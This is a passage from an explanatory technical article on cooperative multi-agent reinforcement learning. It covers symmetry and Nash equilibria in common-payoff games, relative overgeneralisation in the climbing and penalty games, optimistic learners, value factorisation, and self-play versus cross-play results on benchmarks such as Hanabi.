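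Their main example has two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile, and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. In the basic version the taxis are identical. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If p and q are the probabilities that Auto and Mobile serve the group going to work, the expected return is 1 + p + q − 2pq.

The best joint policies send the taxis to different groups, but two copies of one policy cannot do this reliably. With p = q the return is 1 + 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 1.5 when both taxis toss a fair coin. This symmetric optimum is a Nash equilibrium, because if one taxi tosses a fair coin, the other cannot improve the return. However, it is not a joint local optimum, because the return rises to 1.5 + 2t² if one taxi shifts probability t towards work and the other shifts t towards home.

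These results depend on the payoffs. If Auto is allowed only in the work area and Mobile only in the home area, the return becomes 1 + p − q, and gradient ascent sends each taxi to the right place from any starting point. If both groups are large and each needs both taxis, the payoffs are those of the matching game. Tossing coins is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is now the worst symmetric policy instead of the best.

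In any common-payoff game, a joint policy that is locally optimal among those respecting a chosen set of player symmetries is a Nash equilibrium. The proof is by contradiction. If one player could gain by switching to some action, then that player and all those interchangeable with it could each switch to it with a small probability ε. With ten such players and ε = 0.001, the chance that exactly one switches is about 0.99%, and the chance that two or more do is about 0.004%. For small enough ε, the gain from single switches outweighs any harm from multiple ones, so the joint policy could not have been locally optimal.

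When agents share parameters and their shared policy reaches a local optimum, retraining one agent while the others stay fixed cannot raise the return, so any improvement requires at least two agents to change together. If the agents' payoffs differ from the common payoff by at most ε, an agent can gain at most 2ε by changing its policy alone.

The best achievable value depends on which symmetries the policies must respect. In another example from the paper, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, each holding food or drink, and a group of guests at each corner can reach three of them. Each group adds 2 to the total if it can get both food and drink, 1 if it can get only drink, and 0 if it can get no drink. If all four robots must share a policy, the best they can do is each hold food with probability √2 − 1 (about 41%), which gives an expected total of about 6.6. If only opposite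 robots must share a policy, one pair can hold food and the other drink, for a total of 8.

In some games the asymmetric optimum is hardly worth pursuing. Suppose ten robots earn 1 if all play a, 1 + ε if exactly one plays b and the other nine play c, and 0 otherwise. If the robots all run the same policy and aim for the second outcome, they do best when each plays b with probability 10% and c otherwise, but they succeed only 39% of the time. For small ε, the best shared policy is to play a.

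Agents can use private information to break some of the symmetry. Emmons and colleagues describe two robots that each value a resource at 6 or 4, with equal probability, and can act cautiously or aggressively. If both are cautious, one gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, it gets the resource, and if both are aggressive, they destroy it. In the best shared policy, a robot with the higher value is aggressive one time in six. The paper's appendix gives this policy an expected return of about 4.28, which must be an error, since always being cautious would return 5 on average. The stated payoffs give about 5.04. An asymmetric policy has an expected return of 5.25.

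A second theorem covers joint deviations. Except in degenerate games, a symmetric local optimum is also a local optimum among all joint policies if and only if it is deterministic. The degenerate cases are deterministic equilibria at which two or more players are indifferent between actions, as in the game with actions a, b and c, and mixed equilibria in which randomising does not affect the return.

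To see how often mixed optima arise, Emmons and colleagues ran two local search methods on games from GAMUT, a suite of game generators. The methods were sequential least squares programming, a standard optimiser, and the replicator dynamic, in which an action's share grows when it earns more than average. In the random games, payoffs ranged from −100 to 100. In the coordination games, payoffs were positive when all players chose the same action and negative otherwise. The researchers drew 100 games of each size, with two to five players and two to five actions. They ran each method from ten random starts per game and used the best of the 20 results to approximate the true symmetric optimum, which is too hard to compute.

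| Result | 2 players, 2 actions | 5 players, 5 actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Random games: best solution is mixed** | 36% | 47% |
| **Random games: one least-squares run finds it** | 92% | 31% |
| **Random games: at least one of ten runs finds it** | 100% | 91% |
| **Coordination games: one least-squares run finds the best solution** | 59% | 25% |
| **Coordination games: at least one of ten runs finds it** | 99% | 92% |

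Across all sizes, the best solution was mixed in 36% to 60% of the random games, and therefore unstable under joint changes. It was never mixed in the coordination games, because their construction rules out a mixed best solution. The two search methods performed almost equally well. The coordination games were harder for a single run than the random games, even at the smallest size, where a run missed the better of two matches about 40% of the time.

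The researchers also measured how much instability could reduce the return. They made the worst possible vanishingly small change to the payoffs of the unstable random games and let all players switch to their best responses at once. The return fell by 56% to 90% on average, depending on the size of the game. It would also fall in the taxi game if both drivers came to see work as very slightly better and both went there. These figures describe random payoff tables, so they do not show how common mixed optima are in the tasks people design for learning agents. The first theorem is also limited in practice because its proof moves a little probability onto a single action, which policies such as a normal distribution over steering angles do not allow.

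### Gradient search by independent learners

The agents in a common-payoff game can use gradient ascent to improve their shared return without a central optimiser. In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues prove that if all the agents learn at the same time, separate gradient ascent by each agent makes exactly the same updates as joint gradient ascent on all their parameters. The gradient estimate depends on the logarithm of the probability of a joint action. Since the agents choose independently, this logarithm is a sum with one term per agent, and each agent's parameters appear only in its own term. Decentralised learning therefore doesn't create the extra stopping points, because a central optimiser restricted to the same separate policies would have all of them too.

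Peshkin and colleagues test the method on a three-state game from Boutilier. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, worth 5, and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents choose between two actions and receive 10 if they match and −10 if they do not. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium as long as the second agent would play each action on the risky branch with a probability between 25% and 75%. The first agent then cannot expect more than 5 from the risky branch, and the second agent never acts, so it has no reason to commit to one action.

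In a sample run, the agents first drifted towards this safe equilibrium but later left it, and over ten runs the average return came close to 10. The paper attributes the escape to its policy encoding, an exponential formula that keeps every probability strictly between 0 and 1. The first agent therefore kept entering the risky branch occasionally, which gave the second a slight incentive to favour one action. The same encoding can also slow learning. In the matching game, it multiplies A's slope by p(1 − p), which is close to zero whenever A is nearly certain to choose one action, even the wrong one.

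Peshkin and colleagues also claim that every strict Nash equilibrium (one at which any agent that deviates alone does worse) is a local optimum for gradient search. Their proof considers only one agent's changes at a time, which is not enough for continuous parameters, as the return −x² − y² + 4xy shows. They also show that some local optima are not Nash equilibria, which can happen when an agent cannot represent all of its options freely. Suppose a forgetful agent in effect plays Hi-Lo with itself by acting twice, with the same probability p of playing 0 each time. It earns 2 for two 0s, 1 for two 1s and nothing otherwise. Its return is 2p² + (1 − p)², which has a local maximum at p = 0, though p = 1 would be twice as good.

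In a larger test, two agents played simulated football on a small grid against one scripted opponent. They saw only the adjacent cells and who had the ball. Without the option to pass, the agents did worse against two of three opponents, so they had learned to make use of each other. Against a defender and more than two attackers, they mostly ran to their own goal and stayed there. The paper does not establish how close any of these policies came to the optimum.

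### What later convergence theorems add

From 2021, researchers proved how fast such learning converges in Markov potential games. These are many-step games with a single function that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own return whenever only that agent changes its policy. In a common-payoff game, the shared return is such a function. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) shows that independent gradient ascent takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² to reach a joint policy at which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own policy alone. If the agents must estimate their gradients from experience, the bound grows to 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64.

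In games with several steps, the return is no longer linear in an agent's own policy, because the policy also affects which states the agent visits. But with the other agents' policies fixed, the most an agent can gain by changing its own is still bounded by a constant times its steepest available slope. For a single agent, this weaker property means that every stationary point is globally optimal. For a team, it covers only changes by one agent at a time, so it shows that stationary points are Nash equilibria but not that they are optimal for the team. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that the two are equivalent for agents that see the full state, set each action probability directly and visit every state with positive probability.

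*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) also compares how many steps independent learners and a central learner need. The bound grows with the sum of the agents' numbers of actions for independent learners, and with the product for a central learner. For ten agents with five actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is 9,765,625. However, the central learner reaches a global optimum, while independent learners are guaranteed only to reach a Nash equilibrium.

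The same paper shows that strict Nash equilibria are strict local maxima of the return, and that equilibria in which every agent gives every action a positive probability are saddles, unless the return is constant. Learners seldom stop at saddles. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) proves that, under standard assumptions about noise, stochastic gradient learning converges to a strict saddle with probability zero.

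Agents that share a reward climb the same function, but they still face inferior stationary points that a single agent with freely chosen action probabilities does not. Garrido-Merchán attributes every difference between multi-agent and single-agent optimisation to a rotation of the agents' gradients, which appears when they climb different objectives and can keep them circling. Rotation cannot explain these inferior stationary points, because it does not occur when agents share a reward.

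Recent work extends the guarantees to harder settings but does not strengthen their conclusion. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) lists results for faster gradient methods, for long-run average rewards and for agents that see only their own costs. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) studies large teams in which one global agent and many similar local agents take turns improving, and each turn raises a common function.

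Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, drop the assumption that agents see the full state. Their agents see only their own actions and observations, do not communicate, and remember a limited window of recent history. The number of samples needed for learning does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. Jordan and Kamgarpour instead assume that each agent's actions affect only its own part of the state, so that agents interact only through the reward, and that old information quickly loses its relevance. The goal in all three papers is to learn approximate Nash equilibria.

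### Value and compatibility

In an experiment from *Gradient play in stochastic games*, two agents repeatedly chose between two networks, with Hi-Lo payoffs. The game has 13 strict equilibria, and runs from different random starts ended at different equilibria with different total rewards. In every run, the reward rose steadily and the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy alone fell to zero, so a researcher who watched only those two curves would have judged each run a success.

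Repeating the training and keeping the best run helps with this problem, as the GAMUT results show, but it does not make agents from separate runs compatible. In the matching game, almost every run reaches a maximum worth 1, so there is no better run to keep. Agents from separate runs average only ½ together, the same as if they had tossed coins without any training. A strong enough bonus for randomness would leave the coin-tossing pair as the only stationary point, but that pair also earns ½.

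## How learners settle on a worse equilibrium, and what optimistic methods repair

Learners that reach a worse equilibrium can get stuck there. Claus and Boutilier traced the reason so many reach one to early training, when each agent's partner is still trying actions more or less at random, so an action that would be excellent with the right partner can look terrible.

They compared independent learners, which ignore the other agent, with joint-action learners, which see what their partner does. A joint-action learner estimates the value of every combination of actions, counts how often its partner has played each action, and uses those counts to calculate the average value of each of its own actions.

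Both kinds of learner chose actions by Boltzmann exploration, which gives an action with estimated value Q a probability proportional to e^(Q/T). The temperature T starts high, making the choice nearly random, and then falls, so the agent increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. In the matching game, the joint-action learners coordinated only slightly sooner than the independent ones, because averaging joint values over a partner's past behaviour gives almost the same numbers that an independent learner estimates directly.

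### The penalty game and the climbing game

Claus and Boutilier then tried two harder common-payoff games, which researchers still use as tests. In the penalty game, k is zero or negative.

| | B plays 0 | B plays 1 | B plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 0** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **A plays 1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A plays 2** | k | 0 | 10 |

The agents can earn 10 by matching on 0 or on 2. Matching on 1 is also an equilibrium, but it earns only 2. If B picks uniformly at random, A's actions 0 and 2 each average (10 + k)/3, and action 1 averages 2/3. Action 1 therefore looks best to A whenever k is below −8. With k = −100, for example, actions 0 and 2 each average −30, while action 1 still averages 2/3.

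Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty k from 0 to −100, with 100 trials per setting, and found that the agents reached an optimum less often as the penalty grew. At −100, the researchers considered convergence to the match worth 2 virtually assured. The joint-action learners correctly estimated that two other matches were worth 10 each, but neither agent could reach one by changing only its own action.

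The climbing game has a single optimum, so there is no tie to break.

| | B plays 0 | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | A's average with a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 0** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −19/3 ≈ −6.3 |
| **A plays 1** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −23/3 ≈ −7.7 |
| **A plays 2** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 11/3 ≈ 3.7 |

In the run that Claus and Boutilier describe, both agents first settled on action 2, for a reward of 5. This is not an equilibrium, and B soon learned that action 1 gave a reward of 6 as long as A kept choosing action 2. A then switched to action 1 as well, which raised the reward to 7, and both agents stayed there, 4 below the optimum.

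### Relative overgeneralisation

The agents missed the 11 because of relative overgeneralisation, a learner's preference for an action that does tolerably with many partner actions over one that is best with the right partner action. In the climbing game it works as follows:

1. B's early choices are close to random, so A's action 0 averages about −6.3 and its action 2 about 3.7.
2. A shifts towards action 2.
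3. B now seldom meets A's action 0. Against A's action 2, B's own action 0 earns nothing, while its actions 1 and 2 earn 6 and 5, so B abandons action 0 as well.
4. When B moves to action 1, A's action 0 becomes worse still, since it now earns −30.

By the end, action 0 would have been A's best response only if B played 0 more than 77% of the time and 1 otherwise. The early estimate of −6.3 was correct for a partner that played randomly, so more data of the same kind would have confirmed it.

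The payoffs also determine the order in which the agents switch actions. Suppose each agent usually plays its favourite action but sometimes explores by picking uniformly among all three. While A favours 2, B does better with 1 than with 2 only if A explores less than 12% of the time. Once B favours 1, A does better with 1 than with 2 only if B explores less than about 8% of the time. As exploration declines, B should therefore switch to 1 before A does.

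The optimum is much less fragile. If B favours 0, A's best response remains 0 until B explores more than half the time. Two agents that found the reward of 11 early would probably keep it, but a random start pushes them away from it.

Claus and Boutilier proved that both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium if they try every action infinitely often, lower their learning rates slowly enough and let exploration fade. That equilibrium may not be the best one, and convergence can be slow. A joint-action learner that has seen its partner choose action 2 in hundreds of rounds needs a lot of contrary evidence before it predicts a different action.

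### Five causes of failure

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, list five reasons why independent learners fail to coordinate:

- **Pareto-selection:** the game has incompatible optima.
- **Non-stationarity:** an agent's environment changes as its partners learn. Garrido-Merchán notes that an independent learner faces a true Markov decision process only while the other agents' policies are fixed.
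- **Stochasticity:** when a reward changes, an agent cannot tell whether the game is random or a partner acted differently.
- **Alter-exploration:** one agent's experiments disturb what the others learn. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 5%, this is about 10% with two agents and 40% with ten.
- **Shadowed equilibria:** penalties for a mismatch surround a good equilibrium and make it unattractive to learners.

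Of the causes listed, only Pareto-selection involves choosing among equal optima. The others can stop agents from finding an optimum even when there is only one.

Formally, a joint policy shadows an equilibrium if the lowest reward that can result when one agent deviates alone is lower for the equilibrium than for that joint policy. In the climbing game, this lowest reward is −30 for either equilibrium but 0 for "both play 2". So "both play 2" shadows both equilibria, although it is not an equilibrium itself.

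Shadowing does not guarantee failure. In the penalty game with k = −1, the match on 1 shadows the two better matches, but action 0 still looks better than action 1 with a partner who chooses at random, because it averages 3 and action 1 averages 2/3.

### Ignoring a partner's mistakes

Most repairs make the learner optimistic, so it judges an action by how well it could turn out with a cooperative partner. Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed the purest version, distributed Q-learning, in 2000. Each agent raises its estimate of an action when a result is better than expected and ignores worse results. In the climbing game, A's estimates for its three actions become 11, 7 and 6, and B's become 11, 7 and 5, so both agents choose action 0.

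Optimism works well in deterministic games, but a purely optimistic agent cannot tell whether a low reward came from chance or from a partner's mistake. Matignon and colleagues tested this kind of agent on Kapetanakis and Kudenko's version of the climbing game, which replaces the reward of 7 with an equal chance of 14 or 0. The average is still 7, but the agent uses the highest reward it has received as its estimate, so it prefers the possible 14 to the reliable 11.

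Hysteretic Q-learning is a less extreme method that raises an estimate at rate α after a good result and lowers it at a smaller rate β after a bad one. With small steps, the estimate settles where the expected upward and downward corrections balance. For A to rank action 0 first in the ordinary climbing game while B plays at random, β must be less than a seventh of α. But if both agents keep playing 1 in the coin-toss version, A's estimate of that action settles at 14α/(α + β), which is below 11 only if β is more than 3/11 of α. No ratio of β to α meets both conditions, so the method also depends on exploration fading at the right speed.

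Lenient learners become less optimistic over time. They tend to ignore low rewards early, when their partners are mostly exploring, and ignore fewer of an action's low rewards the more often they have chosen it. The designer then has to tune two schedules, one for leniency and one for exploration.

Matignon and colleagues developed recursive FMQ from an earlier method by Kapetanakis and Kudenko. It is more optimistic about an action the more often that action earns its highest reward. For each action, it tracks the average reward Q, the highest reward Qmax and the frequency F of that highest reward, then values the action at (1 − F)Q + F·Qmax. If both agents keep playing 1 in the coin-toss game, F is about one half and the value is 10.5. If both keep playing 0, F is 1 and the value is 11, so the method narrowly favors 0, the better match.

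Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials for each entry below, using the best exploration settings they found for each method. In the fully random version, every payoff is one of two equally likely values. Eight of the nine averages are the same as before, and one payoff that was 0 now averages 6.

| Trials that reached an optimum | Ordinary Q-learning | Distributed | Hysteretic | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
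| **Penalty game, k = 0** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Penalty game, k = −100** | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Climbing game** | 16% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Climbing game, one random payoff** | not tested | 7% | 82% | 100% |
| **Climbing game, all payoffs random** | not tested | not tested | 0% | 58% |

Ordinary Q-learning succeeded 97% of the time in Matignon and colleagues' tests, while Claus and Boutilier saw such learners fail at k = −100, because the exploration was tuned differently. With a starting temperature of 5,000, Matignon and colleagues found a success rate of 0% if the temperature fell by 10% per step, 97% if it fell by 0.3%, and 73% if it fell by 0.2%. An independent learner's score on these games therefore depends partly on how well someone tuned its exploration.

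Noise and additional agents made the task harder. In a random penalty game with five agents, recursive FMQ succeeded in 94% of trials, hysteretic learning in 56%, ordinary Q-learning in 10% and distributed Q-learning in none. However, recursive FMQ works only in one-shot games.

Matignon and colleagues also tested a pursuit task in which two predators had to catch a prey on a grid and lost 50 points if they collided or attacked without support. Hysteretic learners made about 40 captures per 1,000 steps. Distributed Q-learners, which ignore penalties, made about 25 and incurred nearly twice as many penalties.

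### Optimism in policy gradients

These early methods stored values in a table. Later work applied optimism to neural networks trained by policy gradients, which make actions more likely if they turn out better than expected and less likely otherwise.

In *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022) train a critic to estimate the value of every joint action. When an agent updates its policy, it assumes that its partners will respond with the actions that have the highest estimated value for the team. The partners' actual behaviour still generates the data, but it no longer lowers the value of a good action. In the climbing game, A would again compare 11, 7 and 6.

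Pareto Actor-Critic was the only method tested that reached an optimum in the penalty game and in both a two-agent and a three-agent climbing game. It also earned the highest returns in a task where two agents must push a boulder together and lose points for pushing alone. Its returns there were negative for the first half of training because its agents kept attempting the joint push despite the penalties. The main drawback is the computation needed to search the partners' joint actions. Ten agents with four actions each have more than a million joint actions.

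Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, avoid this search with a much simpler change. A policy-gradient method computes an advantage for each action taken, which is how much better the result was than the agent's current average. The paper's method, OptiMAPPO, sets every negative advantage to zero. An agent still learns from better-than-average results, but worse-than-average results do not directly reduce an action's probability.

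A one-shot version of the climbing game shows the effect of clipping. When both agents play at random, the average reward is −31/9, or about −3.4. A's action 0 has an average advantage of −2.9 before clipping and 6.0 after it. Action 2 has an average advantage of 7.1 either way, so it still gains the most at first. Clipping helps by keeping A from abandoning action 0. The average reward rises as the agents improve, and once it passes 6, only the rewards of 11 and 7 still have positive advantages.

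Zhao and colleagues had agents play each game 25 times in a row and reported the total reward, so dividing by 25 gives the average reward per game and shows which outcome the agents settled on. MAPPO is a widely used policy-gradient method for teams, and HAPPO and HATRPO are variants that update the agents one after another.

| Method | Climbing: total | Climbing: per step | Penalty, k from −25 to −100: total | Penalty: per step |
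|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MAPPO** | 175 | 7 | 50 | 2 |
| **HAPPO** | 175 | 7 | 50 | 2 |
| **HATRPO** | 150 | 6 | 50 | 2 |
| **OptiMAPPO** | 275 | 11 | 250 | 10 |

The three standard methods all settled on the inferior match in the penalty game. In the climbing game, MAPPO and HAPPO ended at the equilibrium worth 7. HATRPO earned 6 per step, which is not the value of any pure equilibrium. Its agents may have stopped at the joint action worth 6, or different runs may have ended at different joint actions.

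With no penalty, all four methods earned 250. This fits the threshold of k = −8, below which a random partner makes action 1 look best. But Christianos and colleagues found that MAPPO did reach an optimum with a penalty of −100. The two groups got opposite results from the same method on essentially the same game, which suggests that settings matter as much here as they did for Q-learning.

Zhao and colleagues prove that an optimal policy is a fixed point of the clipped update, so the method stays at an optimum once it reaches one, but they do not prove that it will reach one. In experiments, OptiMAPPO beat strong alternatives on 13 of 19 tasks, including simulated robots with a separate agent for each group of joints, and matched them on the rest. Two general exploration methods, by contrast, earned the same rewards as MAPPO (175 and 50) on the two matrix games with penalties. Trying more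 actions does not help much if the learner still rates a good action poorly because of its partner's mistakes.

### The cost of overestimation

Optimism is riskier in deep Q-learning, where a neural network estimates the values. Because these estimates contain errors, a learner that updates from the highest one tends to use a value that is too high. Zhao and colleagues tested a hysteretic deep Q-learner on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The most optimistic setting produced the highest value estimates and the worst performance.

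Recent research on this problem tries to make learners less optimistic. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *QSIM* that if the errors for different joint actions are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the overestimate is at most σ√(2N ln m) for N agents with m actions each. With five actions, the bound is about 2.5σ for two agents and 5.1σ for eight. QSIM lowers the estimates by averaging the value of the best joint action with the values of joint actions in which a single agent deviates from it, giving more weight to deviations whose effects resemble those of the best action.

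On simulated StarCraft battles, the method raised the win rate of QMIX, a popular Q-learning algorithm for teams, from 38% to 76% on one very hard map and from 15% to 57% on another. Win rates don't show which equilibrium the agents reached, though, and the averaging could undervalue states where penalties surround an optimum. If the next state had the payoffs of the climbing game, the variant of QSIM with equal weights would value that state at −6.3 instead of 11, the same error that misleads an independent learner about action 0. The similarity weights would have to correct it.

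### Two optima with the same value

Optimism lets agents identify the actions that could lead to the best result. In the penalty game, the best results of actions 0, 1 and 2 are 10, 2 and 10, so an optimistic agent rejects action 1 but has no reason to prefer 0 to 2. Two agents that each choose between 0 and 2 independently and with equal probability average (10 + k)/2. With k = −100 this is −45, much worse than the reward of 2 they would have earned without optimism.

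Claus and Boutilier observed this problem in a 1998 test with k = −10. Joint-action learners that rated each action only by its best possible result did poorly. When the learners also weighted that result by how likely the partner was to play the matching action, they reached an optimum every time. A mixture of optimistic and ordinary estimates was equally reliable and earned more reward during learning.

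Christianos and colleagues saw the same failure in a neural-network version of Friend-Q, a method in which each agent assumes that its partners will do whatever is best. The method solved both climbing games. In the penalty game, its agents sometimes chose actions from different optima instead of the same one, and received a reward of −100.

Agents that train together can use their common history to break the tie. Distributed Q-learning does this through a second rule that lets an agent change its chosen action only when another action has a strictly higher estimate. The first time the agents happen to match on action 0, both receive 10, raise their estimate of that action and adopt it. If they later match on action 2, its estimate only rises to equal that of action 0, so neither agent switches. The agents never observe each other's actions, but receiving the same reward at the same time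 is enough to keep their choices coordinated.

Wang and Sandholm's algorithm, optimal adaptive learning, uses the history more explicitly. The agents replace the payoffs with a virtual game in which every optimal joint action is worth 1 and every other joint action is worth 0. In the penalty game, this removes both the payoff for matching on 1 and the penalty. Each agent then looks at a random sample of recent joint actions. If the sample includes an optimal joint action and the partners' behaviour is consistent with one, the agent repeats its own part of the most recent optimal play. Otherwise, it plays a best response to the sample, breaking ties at random.

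The algorithm reaches an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 in any team problem with finitely many states and actions, provided the agents see the state and each other's actions. It was the first algorithm with this guarantee. However, it stores a table of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Pareto Actor-Critic also solved the penalty game, although its objective gives actions 0 and 2 the same value whatever the partner does. The likely reason is again that the agents' critics learn from the same joint actions, so if one match happens to occur more often early on, its value can rise first in both agents' estimates.

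Some learning rules find the best value but never commit permanently to one of the tied optimal choices. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen agent at a time picks a new action, choosing each option with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the reward it would bring and T is the noise level. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) extends this rule to problems with many steps and shows that, in a common-payoff problem, the long-run probability of playing a suboptimal joint policy goes to zero as T does.

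In the climbing game with T = 1, the agents would eventually spend about 55 times as long on the match worth 11 as on the match worth 7. Moving from the match worth 7 to the one worth 11 can take a while, because agents that change one at a time must pass through a joint action worth 0 or less. The wait is roughly proportional to e^(7/T), which is about 1,100 for T = 1 and 1.2 million for T = ½. Zhang and colleagues' results concern the long run and give no rate of convergence. In the penalty game, the agents spend equal time on each of the two optima in the long run.

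### Shared parameters and factored values

The design of the networks can also break a tie or rule out some of the optima. Designers often use parameter sharing, in which every agent runs a copy of the same network, so agents that receive the same input have the same action probabilities. This works well for the penalty game as Claus and Boutilier wrote it, because copies that both come to favour 0 or 2 match automatically.

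The benefit depends on how the designer labels the actions. Christianos and colleagues present the penalty game with one agent's labels reversed, so that the agents earn 10 when one plays 0 and the other plays 2. This makes no difference to agents with separate networks, like theirs, but two identical copies of one network could no longer reach either optimum reliably. If each copy tossed a coin to choose between 0 and 2, they would average −45. Their best shared policy would be to play 1 and earn 2. A designer can lift this restriction by giving the network each agent's index as an extra input, but then the network can represent both optima, and which one the agents learn depends on training.

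Value factorisation restricts the critic instead of the policy. A team's value function has an entry for every joint action, too many to store or search when there are many agents. Factorisation builds it from one smaller value function per agent. As Li and colleagues explain, most such methods rely on the individual-global-max condition, which requires that when each agent picks the action with its highest individual value, the resulting joint action has the highest team value. The simplest method, VDN, adds the individual values. QMIX allows any combination in which raising an individual value never lowers the team value.

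Modelling the joint value as a sum of individual values brings relative overgeneralisation back, even with centralised training. If the agents play the climbing game at random, the best additive fit for each joint action is its row average plus its column average, minus the overall average of −31/9. This fit gives "both play 2" a value of 8.8, though the true reward is 5, and "both play 0" a value of −9.2, though the true reward is 11. Each agent would then choose action 2, as an independent learner would.

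QMIX cannot represent the climbing game exactly either. Its rule forces A's actions to keep the same ranking whatever B does, but A should prefer 0 to 1 if B plays 0, and the reverse if B plays 1. More flexible factorisations can do better. In tests by Christianos and colleagues, one of them, QPLEX, reached an optimum in the penalty game and the two-agent climbing game. They also tried a version of Pareto Actor-Critic that builds the team value from pairs of agents. It solved both two-agent games but settled on a worse equilibrium in the three-agent climbing game, where the reward depends on all three actions together.

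No factorisation that satisfies the individual-global-max condition can represent the tie in the penalty game. If "both play 0" and "both play 2" tied for the highest team value, actions 0 and 2 would have to tie for the highest individual value for each agent. The two mismatches would then be optimal as well, because the condition requires the optimal joint actions to form a product set.

A factored value function can still represent either optimum alone by giving one matching pair of actions slightly higher individual values. The random start and the joint actions seen during training determine which pair gets the higher values, so agents from separate runs may still lose 100 per round when they play together.

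## Team score as a measure of cooperation, and Goodhart's law

Two agents can each earn the maximum score with their training partners but lose 100 points per round when paired with each other, so a team's score with its original members can't be used to detect this failure. To test for it, researchers train agents with the same method several times from different random starts, then swap partners between the runs.

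### Self-play and cross-play

The self-play return of a two-agent joint policy π is J(π¹, π²), the return its parts earn with each other. If a separate run produces a second joint policy ρ, there are two ways to mix them, and the cross-play return is the average:

½[J(π¹, ρ²) + J(ρ¹, π²)].

The two terms can differ when the agents have different roles, for example if only A can see what the team needs. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to n agents by taking one agent's policy from each of n joint policies and averaging over every way of assigning the roles. In a three-player game, each player comes from a different training run.

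The entry in row j and column k of the cross-play matrix is the return when A from run j plays with B from run k. The diagonal therefore holds the self-play returns, and the other entries are the returns of mixed pairs. Ten runs give 10 self-play entries and 90 mixed ones. The self-play–cross-play gap is the difference between the average self-play return and the average mixed-pair return.

### A game with a safe third action

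Forkel and colleagues illustrate the gap with a common-payoff game.

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **A plays 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **A plays 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The optimal joint policies are "both play 1" and "both play 2", which earn 2. If A follows one of them and B the other, they get −2. Action 3 earns 1 whatever the partner does. Suppose that four training runs all reach an optimum, two of each kind. Their cross-play matrix is then:

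| | B from run 1 | B from run 2 | B from run 3 | B from run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A from run 1 (plays 1)** | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| **A from run 2 (plays 1)** | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| **A from run 3 (plays 2)** | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| **A from run 4 (plays 2)** | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

The diagonal averages 2, and the other twelve entries average −2/3. With m runs split evenly between the two conventions, the off-diagonal entries average −2/(m − 1), which approaches 0 as m grows.

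Agents that always play 3 earn 1 in both self-play and cross-play. Their self-play return is half that of the optimal teams. In cross-play, they earn more on average than agents from the optimal teams, by 1 if those teams' runs split evenly between the two conventions, unless nearly all the runs settle on the same one. If a share x of a large population plays 1 and the rest play 2, randomly matched pairs average 2(2x − 1)², which exceeds 1 only when one convention has more than about 85% of the runs.

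The optimistic methods that solve the climbing game would do harm here. An optimistic learner judges each action by its best result. These are 2, 2 and 1 for the three actions, so it rules out action 3. An ordinary learner with a random partner gets averages of ⅓, ⅓ and 1, so relative overgeneralisation would at first lead it to favour action 3, which works with every partner.

### Ordinary self-play on three benchmarks

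Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints and try to complete five stacks of cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a private convention in which the hint "blue" means the partner should play the first card from the left.

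*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simulated kitchen of the same name, where agents cook and deliver dishes. The agents see only nearby squares, and often only one of them can see which recipe to cook. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) turned the card game Yokai into a benchmark after recent methods had reached near-perfect cross-play in Hanabi. Yokai players peek at face-down cards and move them into groups by colour, so they must remember where cards went and infer what a partner knows.

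The results below come from agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, without special preparation for unfamiliar partners. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) obtained the first row by replaying four trained teams from Forkel and colleagues, so the first two rows are not independent evidence.

| Benchmark | Self-play | Cross-play | Runs | Games | Source |
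|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hanabi, 2 players** | 24.53 | 15.63 | 4 | 1,024 per pairing | Chirra and colleagues |
| **Hanabi, 2 players** | 24.51 | 15.45 | 4 | 5,000 | Forkel and colleagues |
| **Hanabi, 3 players** | 24.76 | 3.57 | 4 | 5,000 | Forkel and colleagues |
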